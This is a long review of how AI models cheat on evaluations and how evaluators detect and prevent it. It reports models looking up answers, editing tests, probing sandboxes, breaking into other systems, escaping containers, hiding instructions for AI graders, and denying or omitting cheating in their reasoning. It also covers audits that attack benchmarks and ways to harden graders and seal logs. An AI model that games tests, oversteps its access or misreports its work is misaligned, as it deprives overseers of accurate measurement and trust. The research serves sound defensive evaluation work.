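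Dreadnode also counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating, including a search for a task's write-up that found nothing, so a "cheated pass" may be one the model would have earned anyway. Dreadnode's results suggest this happened often. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline runs, only 8 of them without any sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated its score 2.4 times. But when they told it not to cheat, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly, so its original score of 19 was about right and the corrected score of 8 was far too low. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes out of 10 to 9 out of 11.

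Other passes obtained by cheating were almost certainly false. On three of the hardest tasks, models passed a total of 20 times in the baseline runs, always by cheating. Under all three sets of instructions combined, they found only one solution to these tasks without cheating.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the tasks, and a benchmark of tasks that a model can comfortably do will make that model look honest. In Dreadnode's experiment, half of all the attempts to cheat came on five of the 23 tasks, none of which any model had solved cleanly in the baseline runs. In one log that Dreadnode published, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked honestly on a different task for more than 200 messages, ran out of ideas and then searched for a write-up. In ExploitGym, the agents that shared answers were also mostly working on tasks that no model had solved. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR report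 in which reward hacking occurred in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering.

The rate a review finds also depends on how much cheating its monitor misses. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with coding tasks that no model can pass honestly, so every pass was a known case of cheating. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. If a monitor with that lower detection rate found cheating in 10% of runs, the true rate would be between 15% and 24%. Dreadnode's AI judge similarly overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so Dreadnode added a program that searched for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. This more thorough search may partly explain Dreadnode's higher rate.

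A few long runs can account for most of the actions in a count. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its late July incident to Claude Mythos 5, and most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

How often AI models cheat depends on the model, the tasks, the tools and the instructions, so no single rate can describe it. Published scores seldom come with a cheating rate. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the reports that accompany new models and found that four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) test hacking skills. None of the four reported checking those results for cheating, although Anthropic did check its coding results for Claude Opus 4.7.

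### How much of the cheating is tampering

Most of the cheating in these reviews consisted of looking up answers. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, 161 of the 167 cases involved a web search, while only 15 involved infrastructure probing, and nine involved both. Kouremetis and colleagues use "infrastructure probing" to mean looking through the sandbox for the flag, the task's configuration files or the testing platform's own records. This mostly means reading files rather than changing them, so not all of it counts as tampering. Even if all of it did, tampering would make up 9% of the cheating and occur in 3% of the runs. The agents also had no easy way to alter the verdict, because Dreadnode checked the flags outside the sandbox.

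None of the successes CAISI reported is clearly tampering either. Among the failed attempts, CAISI found that several models had edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often. The scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect. Counting only successes would miss these attempts.

The AISI tests probably contain a larger share of tampering. Common tactics included probing the evaluation software for the solution and attacking systems outside the task, such as the machine the model was running on. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. Some runs involved several of these tactics, so adding up the categories would count those runs more than once.

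OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident states that the "vast majority" of the cheating the company sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in version histories. That may be because answers are usually the easiest thing to reach. In *ImpossibleBench*, there was no answer to find, and the models could edit the tests, although the instructions forbade it. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder did most of their cheating by editing the tests (over 79% for each model). So an evaluator who blocks the internet should not assume the remaining cheating will be as harmless as a web search.

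### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows most clearly how cheating can affect a conclusion. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that the model completes half the time. There were over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but it lost all its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust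 measurement.

Marking cheating as failure is cautious for a leaderboard, since a developer gains nothing from a model that cheats, but it can be incautious for a test of dangerous abilities. A model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work, as Claude Opus 4.8 was in Dreadnode's experiment, and its true ability would then be higher than its score. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. At 270 hours, it would have been able to do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

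METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but because of the cheating, METR, an outside evaluator, relied partly on the developer's figures.

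### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI asked models whether they had cheated and found their answers unreliable. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so a false denial is not always a lie. Either way, an evaluator cannot rely on the answer to decide whether the score is valid.

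The models' written reasoning is more informative, but it often leaves out the cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. In one case, Sol's reasoning raised the possibility that using a particular control interface would break the rules, and Sol took a different forbidden action instead.

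These findings seem to conflict with METR's and OpenAI's investigations of the Hugging Face incident, which both found agents describing their deceptions openly. A likely explanation is that faking a tool record takes hours of planning, much of it in writing, while a web search takes one command and little thought. If so, monitors that read reasoning will work best against elaborate tampering and worst against quick shortcuts, but a web search would still be detectable from the command it leaves in the transcript.

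A model's reasoning may not stay informative, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Evaluators who rely on reasoning need to check that it is still informative in each new model.

### Changing the instructions or the task

Telling models not to cheat works surprisingly well for a measure that takes almost no effort. In its standard instruction, Dreadnode told models to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. In the severe version, it also said that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

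| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Cheated passes | Clean passes, as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 | 34.4% |

The share of clean passes rose, so the instructions did not make the models too cautious to do the work. But eight of the 22 models still cheated to pass at least once under the severe instruction. In seven runs, a model referred to the rule and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote that it should not read a write-up it had found, worked without it for another 80 messages, and then read it.

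Dreadnode's two published accounts disagree on whether the instructions made some models cheat more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, counts four models in which the instruction "increased" cheating. The paper attributes such changes to chance, which is the better-supported reading. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and the paper estimates that two identical sets of runs could differ by about four tasks out of 23. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 tasks with no instruction and on 16 with the standard one. But its sessions with the standard instruction were abnormally long, and it did not cheat at all under the severe instruction.

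The kind of cheating also changed. Under the severe instruction, cases involving a web search fell from 161 to 25, while those involving infrastructure probing rose from 15 to 20. That rise could easily be chance, even though seven models that had not probed before did so under the severe instruction. More importantly, probing did not fall, although the instruction listed both behaviours as forbidden. Probing went from 9% of the cheating to almost half, so the remaining cheating was closer to tampering.

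Zhong and colleagues varied both the tasks and the instructions. They made coding tasks impossible by changing a test to contradict the written description, which they told the models to follow. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on large software projects, but on only 2.9% in a similar set of short problems.

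On another set of short problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The best instruction told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger projects, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. An instruction that works on one model or one kind of task may do little on another.

Zhong and colleagues had more success on the larger projects when they let models end a run by reporting that the task was faulty. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that treated the tested cases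 specially. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Letting models report a faulty task still seems worth copying, because so much cheating begins when a model is stuck.

OpenAI reported the largest reduction. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the break-in rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, instead of the simpler set-up for research models. OpenAI's technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to Codex, its coding product, in another.

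An evaluator cannot predict the number of intrusions from a ratio alone. If one agent in ten broke into other systems under the research set-up, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or about 18 among the 17,960 agents in OpenAI's tests of mid-July. The comparison is most relevant to customers, who use the models with these settings. Evaluators often remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. They could keep an instruction to stay within bounds without losing much, but ExploitGym's own rules did not stop the agents in July.

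### Whether training can solve the problem

AISI suggests that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix than catching them, but warns that it may not be easy. The case for this is strong because much of the behaviour seems to come from training. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded it.

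If training can reward cheating by accident, better training should be able to reduce it, and there are signs that it has. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

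A falling rate of rule-breaking is hard to interpret, because an evaluator who sees only the transcripts cannot easily distinguish an honest model from one that hides its cheating well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

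Evaluators test models partly to find out whether the training worked, so they cannot assume that it did when they design the test. Some of the models they test are unfinished or experimental, like the research model in the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

Better training still helps, because it leaves fewer results in doubt and fewer transcripts to investigate. But no rate in these studies is low enough for an evaluator to leave the pipeline unprotected. A model that cheats in one run out of 1,000 has about a 40% chance of cheating at least once on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Looking up one answer would raise its score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters, but gaining control of a server that all the runs share would put the other 499 results in doubt as well.

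## Experiments that attack benchmarks and graders

In an attack experiment, researchers try to get a high score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. The attacker may be a script or an AI model told to cheat. These experiments can expose a weak grader before anyone relies on its results, while log reviews can only find cheating that has already happened.

### Audits of existing benchmarks

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley reported that its automated attacker had beaten eight widely used benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the attacker scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, where an agent operates a desktop computer.

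In May, the same five researchers and a colleague published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. They ran it on ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied. Their score on OSWorld rose from 73% in April to above 90%. The two audits share nearly all their authors, so the second extends the first more than it independently confirms it.

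BenchJack is a coding agent with extra instructions and tools for finding flaws in benchmarks. It reads a benchmark's code to see where the grader relies on something the tested model controls, then searches for known kinds of flaws. It then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's normal entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a tested model during a real run. But BenchJack can study all the grader's code beforehand, which many tested models cannot do.

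Wang and colleagues sort the 219 flaws they found into eight classes. Five concern access and trust: the model and the grader share an environment, the model can access the answers, the grader runs code from the submission, the grader accepts as true the results that this code reports, or the model has more permissions than it needs. The other three concern judgement: the grader matches text too loosely, its logic accepts work that doesn't do the task, or it is a language model that follows instructions hidden in the submission.

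Grading inside an environment that the model controlled did the most damage. Flaws of this kind were less common than some others, but they tended to make every task in a benchmark exploitable. On SWE-bench, for example, the evaluator restores the original test files before grading but keeps other files that the model has added, and one of these could turn every reported failure into a pass. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the agent could read a file containing the reference answers to all 812 tasks, according to *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, the Berkeley team's blog post about a separate audit of 13 benchmarks.

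Models can also find flaws without seeing the grader's code. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for shortcuts on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The models managed to cheat on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which had read the code, beat nearly all the tasks in Terminal-Bench. Keeping a grader's code private protects some tasks, but too few to rely on.

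### Locking the scoring program and the test data

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two simple protections separately and together. An agent had to improve a small machine-learning system that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of sentences. The agent could edit any file in its workspace, including the program that calculated the score. The first protection calculated the score with a clean copy of that program, kept outside the workspace. The second stopped the training program from opening the test data. In every run, a scripted attacker tried to get around both.

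| Protection | Altered the score | Read the test data | Succeeded either way (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% (97% to 100%) |
| Scoring program locked | 0% | 100% | 100% (97% to 100%) |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 100% (97% to 100%) |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% (0% to 3%) |

Each row covers 120 runs with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both. Either protection alone left the attacker's overall success rate at 100%, because the attacker could use the other route. The two together stopped every attack, although after 120 runs the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. That limit applies only to this attack script, and a more inventive attacker might do better. For example, the block on test data can miss files opened by a separate program that the agent starts.

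Both protections together made the median run only about 2% longer when the agent changed nothing. When the models worked freely, locking the scoring program made runs about 25% to 31% longer, an increase most evaluators could accept. Part of that increase came from the extra trusted calculations.

### Repairing graders one attack at a time

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each flaw found in an audit. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and patching cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. It fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, although there may be exploits that BenchJack did not find. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their graders still relied on an environment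 that the model could change.

Before patching the grader, Zeng and colleagues moved it into a clean container that the agent could not modify, and copied only the agent's output into it. They then ran a loop in which a model attacked the grader and a second copy of the model repaired it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses the same approach and describes a simple repair to KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast code for graphics chips. KernelBench timed each program with a clock that the submitted code could alter, so a slow program could appear infinitely fast. The repair runs the clock in a separate process that the submission cannot alter.

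Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in the loop and compensated by letting the attacking copy read the grader's code. They then tested the repaired graders on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks against three stronger models. Of these, Claude Opus 5 was the most successful attacker.

| What Claude Opus 5 knew | Original grader | Grader moved to a clean container | After the repair loop |
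|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published examples of attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded. Moving the grader defeated most attacks based on published examples but made almost no difference to a model that had read the grader's code. The clean container still received much of the agent's workspace and ran the agent's code, and the result came from the same place.

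One of the tasks, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why the loop needed many rounds. At first, the agent's submission could replace the real tests. The first repair to the grader accepted only one source file from the submission, so the attacker used that file to disable a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The grader was then given its own comparison function, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks faked answers or skipped tests. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version of the grader, but succeeded in all three against a version that had been repaired only once, after a whole batch of attacks.

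Repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. The loop therefore checked every repair against known good solutions and had a model solve the task again. Honest runs by Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time with these checks and 71.2% without them.

A success rate of 63% is still far too high for a test whose grader is public. The rate was falling slowly when the loop ended, from 67.0% after ten rounds to 63.1% after fifteen, so more rounds would probably have helped a little. A fundamental improvement would require a grader that does not depend on what the agent's code reports.

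### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield to check the whole path from the agent's first action to the published score. It tests a run against seven conditions:

1. The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden tests and answers.
2. The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Nothing passes from the agent to the grader except the outputs that the task asks for.
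4. The score comes from the grader's own output and not from a file that the agent could have written.
5. A crash, a time-out or garbled output never counts as a pass.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files do not reveal secrets or affect later runs.
7. Work that passes really does what the task intended.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether each safeguard, used alone, would have made 419 recorded episodes of cheating impossible. Running the grader in a separate environment was the most effective, and for each of the first four conditions it would have closed the route in 82% to 95% of the tasks that had one. Hiding the grader's files until the agent had finished would have achieved most of that benefit for the first condition. Blocking the internet would have closed only about 2% of the routes it was meant to affect, because nearly all these attacks were local. None of the safeguards would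 have helped with the fifth or seventh condition, which depend on how the grader interprets a result.

The 82% to 95% figure seems to conflict with Claude Opus 5's 96.1% success rate against a separate grader because the agents in the recorded episodes had no chance to respond to the new safeguard, whereas Opus 5 could read the grader's code and look for another way to exploit it. A separate grader therefore defends well against shortcuts that models happen to find, but poorly against a model that has studied the grader.

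BenchShield also collects evidence from the computers that run the test, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. In an experiment with 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. It did not clear any of the 60 runs that contained a deliberate exploit, but it wrongly flagged the agent in three of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. A language model given the transcript but not this evidence was right only 36% of the time. Evaluators who review transcripts alone may therefore miss the evidence needed to tell whether an attack affected the score.

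### How separated grading works

The clean container failed when the grader had to run the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench for this case. They assumed that the code would take over the environment where the tests run, so SplitBench keeps the expected answers and makes the final decision elsewhere.

One of the expected answers in the DeepSWE slicing task is "ace". The agent works in its own environment on the source code of the scripting language's interpreter. It can run the interpreter as often as it likes, but these runs don't count towards the result.

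When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment and captures the files the agent changed in the interpreter's source folder, except test files and anything the agent compiled. It captures nothing else from the agent's machine, so replacing a system utility, as one agent did on Terminal-Bench, has no effect on grading.

SplitBench copies the captured files into a clean copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter. It then creates a fresh environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark ran together. The slicing task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, in four groups. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on the inputs and returns the output. Nothing in this environment, including the adapter, contains the expected results. The environment has no internet connection, and SplitBench destroys it afterwards.

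A trusted outside component, called the Oracle, holds "ace" and the other answers and compares them with the returned values to decide whether the agent has passed. If the agent's code takes over the adapter and reports that every test passed, the Oracle rejects the report because it accepts only the values. It also requires a fixed format and a limited size, and it treats a crash or a time-out as a failure. To pass, the agent's code must produce "ace" without access to the answer, and on a well-tested task the practical way to do that is to solve the task.

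The fresh environments prevent one test from interfering with another. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a single program that works in both Python and C. The original grader ran it in both languages in the same environment, so the Python run could replace the compiled C program with one that printed the right answer. SplitBench uses a separate environment for each language, so the Python run cannot alter the C program.

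### What happened when SplitBench was attacked

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert existing tasks to the new design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The agents converted 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE, or 180 of 202 in total. A second agent reviewed every conversion and found at least one security problem in 67 of them, which the first agent then had to fix.

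The converted tasks grade honest work almost exactly as the originals do. When both graders marked the same files, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Five of the 18 disagreements occurred because the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In another twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

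During conversion, the agents also wrote 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is strong evidence against those graders. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence for SplitBench than it seems, because Houlamy and colleagues included a conversion in the study only if it rejected all its attacks.

In a later, better test, Claude Opus 5.5 attacked every converted task. In one set of attempts, it could read everything about the grading except the hidden data. It completed 168 of these attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). In the other set, it had only a general description of SplitBench. It completed 139 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 117 (84%). The model's own safeguards stopped the remaining 53 attempts.

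No attack succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the experiment's rules excluded some of the most dangerous attacks. They barred Opus 5.5 from escaping its container or attacking the network controls. OpenAI's agents escaped a container in July, and a similar escape would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up.

### What the successful attacks reveal about weak tests

Of the 42 attacks that succeeded with full knowledge of the grading, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks. One task asks the agent to count the tokens (the units of text a model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Two other tasks ask for a program that recreates an image, and their tests accepted a single-pixel image.

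SplitBench protected these tests, but they did not measure what they were supposed to. It keeps the original tests so that the converted scores remain comparable, which means it keeps their faults too. Over both sets of attempts, Opus 5.5 found weak tests in 34 tasks, 29 in Terminal-Bench (43% of the converted tasks) and five in DeepSWE (4%). The overall rejection rate of 75% therefore depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks and would probably be lower for Terminal-Bench alone. For the same reason, it is not directly comparable with the 63% success rate that Zeng and colleagues measured.

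Five of the other nine successes relied on answers that were already public. One resulted from a conversion mistake, a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the winning move in a chess puzzle. A careful human reader would have noticed the comment, but the AI reviewer had approved it.

In the last three, the agent's code produced the right values without doing the required work. One task asked for new statistical functions in a software library, and the submission quietly passed the calculations to another library that already had them. The Oracle checks only the values, not how the code produced them, so someone has to look at the submission itself to find such cases.

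Evaluators can use attacks like these to check a benchmark with little effort before using it. If they find that a single pixel passes, they can tighten the test, which will also help against honest mistakes.

### What separated grading leaves open

SplitBench controls which internet addresses an agent can reach but not what it does there. OpenAI's agents misused a permitted package server in July, and SplitBench's filter would have let their traffic through. Houlamy and colleagues suggest a filter that examines individual requests, which would require the evaluator to decrypt the agent's traffic.

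SplitBench also cannot hide answers that are already public, as they are for both benchmarks in the study. Opus 5.5 passed some tasks by using memorized answers or finding answers online. Evaluators can keep new test inputs private, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the tests.

SplitBench excluded 14 tasks that did not fit the design because they needed special privileges, set a speed target or asked for something other than a set of files, such as a running server. Tests in which an agent operates a browser or a desktop are also hard to fit, since the result is often the state of a running system. SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing features. In 87 of the DeepSWE tasks, it accepts the results of these tests as the original test program reports them, so an agent could hide damage to an old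 feature, though it would still have to produce the right values for the new one.

### Graders that are language models

Separated grading needs an expected answer, and many tasks don't have one. A report may have no single correct version, and there may be no simple test of whether an agent handled a booking well. Evaluators often use a language model to grade such work. Moving this grader to a separate machine protects its software, but the grader still has to read what the tested model wrote.

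*Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites. The experimenters rewrote each agent's reasoning but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one case, an agent selected 31 March as a check-in date instead of 30 March, and the grader detected the mistake. When the experimenters rewrote the reasoning to include a claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, the grader passed the run, even though it still had the evidence of the mistake.

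Invented progress of this kind was the most effective manipulation. It raised the pass rates of GPT-4o and another grader on failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. Telling the grader not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 points to 3 for the more resistant o4-mini. Graders that resisted manipulation better often also rejected more genuine successes. All the graders date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

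Language models can misjudge an agent's work even when nobody is trying to fool them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well language models used as graders distinguish real successes from runs that only appeared successful. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, no grader scored above 0.65, even with a full specification of the task. On another, graders tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, whether or not the actions had changed anything.

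A tested model can also hide instructions to the grader in its work, as OpenAI's model did when it renamed its spreadsheets. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites a study in which the attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a small model. Attackers got past individual defences in 32% to 67% of cases. Using a committee of seven different models as graders reduced the success rate to as little as 10% to 19%.

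*Singularity-Bench* (2026) added a language model that inspected every file the agent submitted, and attacking agents still found three ways around it. Some rewrote logs that should have been read-only, which removed the evidence. Others took over the grading environment, then changed the grader's instructions or bypassed the grader. Better isolation should prevent both. The remaining agents left everything in place and added an innocent explanation of what they had done, which the grader accepted. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the grader had to read the explanation as part of the work.

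Giving the grader evidence that the tested model did not write should help, as it did in BenchShield. But the graders in *Gaming the Judge* had screenshots and were still misled by the text. Where possible, a program should check the facts, such as the date in the booking, and the language model should grade only what needs judgement.

### From possible attacks to what models do unprompted

The attackers in these audits and defence tests were scripts or models instructed to cheat. BenchJack's near-perfect scores prove only that the graders would accept fake work, not that any published score is fake. Known cases of unprompted cheating are usually less extreme. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied answers from the version history in 24.4% of its SWE-bench runs. Correcting for this lowered its score from 81.4% to 76.2%, whereas an attacker could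 have scored close to 100% on the same benchmark.

Atinafu and Cohen compared a scripted attacker with models that were only asked to improve the score. The attacker always tried to read the test data and the models never did, but the models edited the scoring program in half of their runs. That figure may overstate deliberate tampering, because it counts any change to the program, and both models were small and old enough to have edited the wrong file by mistake. Each figure also combines equal numbers of two kinds of agent, so one kind could have made all the edits.

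Collections of real attacks also cannot be used to estimate how often models cheat in general. Zheng and colleagues found cheating in 314 of their 456 recorded runs (69%), but they had selected those runs from more than 31,000, and some of the agents had been encouraged to cheat. The collection is more useful for studying when agents cheat. Half of the first attempts came at least 60% of the way through the run, usually after a period of honest work. This fits the log reviews, in which models often cheated once they were stuck.

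Attack experiments can also underestimate how vulnerable benchmarks and graders are. When Houlamy and colleagues tried to attack the original graders, the model's safeguards interfered with 264 of 360 attempts. A model without those safeguards, or a more capable one, might find attacks that these attempts missed. Evaluators should therefore repeat such attacks with each new generation of models. To check whether a particular score is genuine, they still need a record of that run which the tested model could not rewrite.

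## What sealed records can and cannot prove

An evaluator can seal the log of a run so that anyone can detect later changes. The basic methods are decades old and take little computation, and researchers have recently applied related ones to whole AI benchmarks. All of these methods protect a record only after it is written, so they don't help if the entry was false to begin with.

### Hashes and hash chains

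A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing. An evaluator who has kept only the hash can therefore check whether a log of any size has changed since it was hashed.

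A log grows during a run, so it is more useful to hash each entry as it arrives. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and the chain starts from an agreed value such as a row of zeros. The table shows a log with four entries and what happens when someone changes the third. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

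| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent submits its files | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Interpreter builds | a940 | a940 |
| 3. Slicing test failed (changed to "passed") | 3bd2 | 91c6 |
| 4. Run ends | e85f | 20ab |

If the forger changes only the word "failed", a checker who recomputes the third hash gets 91c6 instead of the 3bd2 recorded in the log. If the forger corrects that hash too, the fourth hash no longer matches, even though the fourth entry is unchanged. The forger has to replace every hash from the change onwards, including the last one, and anyone who kept the original last hash, e85f, will notice.

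The last hash therefore determines the whole log. Kao (2026) proves this in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* by working backwards. If two logs of the same length end in the same hash, they must have the same last entry and the same hash before it, unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. The same reasoning applies to that earlier hash, and so on back to the first entry.

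### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the last hash of a chain requires recomputing every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the evaluator hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single top hash. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a change to any record alters the hashes on every level above it, including the top hash.

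To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the evaluator supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. The checker hashes the third entry, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the outcome with the top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

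Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was in the log, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. An evaluator could use such a proof to show that a disputed tool call was in the sealed transcript without publishing the rest, which may contain hidden tests.

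### Who could still rewrite the log

A hash chain alone stops a forger only if they cannot replace all the later hashes. Someone who controls the whole log can quickly rebuild the chain so that it looks consistent. They can also cut entries off the end, since the first three entries in the example form a valid chain on their own.

Adding a secret key makes rebuilding harder, because nobody without the key can compute the hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on logs of ten entries in which the check caught all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. The attacker in this test did not have the key, but an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log will often find it there.

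*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log that reveals tampering with entries written before a break-in. The logging machine shares a starting key with a second, trusted machine. It authenticates each entry with the current key, hashes that key to get the next, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot recover the earlier keys, so they can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first, so it detects the missing entries when it next receives the log. A finished log also ends with an authenticated closing entry, so an intruder cannot shorten it without being detected.

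This design assumes that the logging machine was trustworthy at the start, because an operator who secretly keeps a copy of the first key can forge the entire log. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the 1998 version of the paper, adds that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it would take write-once storage or a paper printout. It also points out that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most evaluators have such a connection, so for them erased keys are a backup for when it fails.

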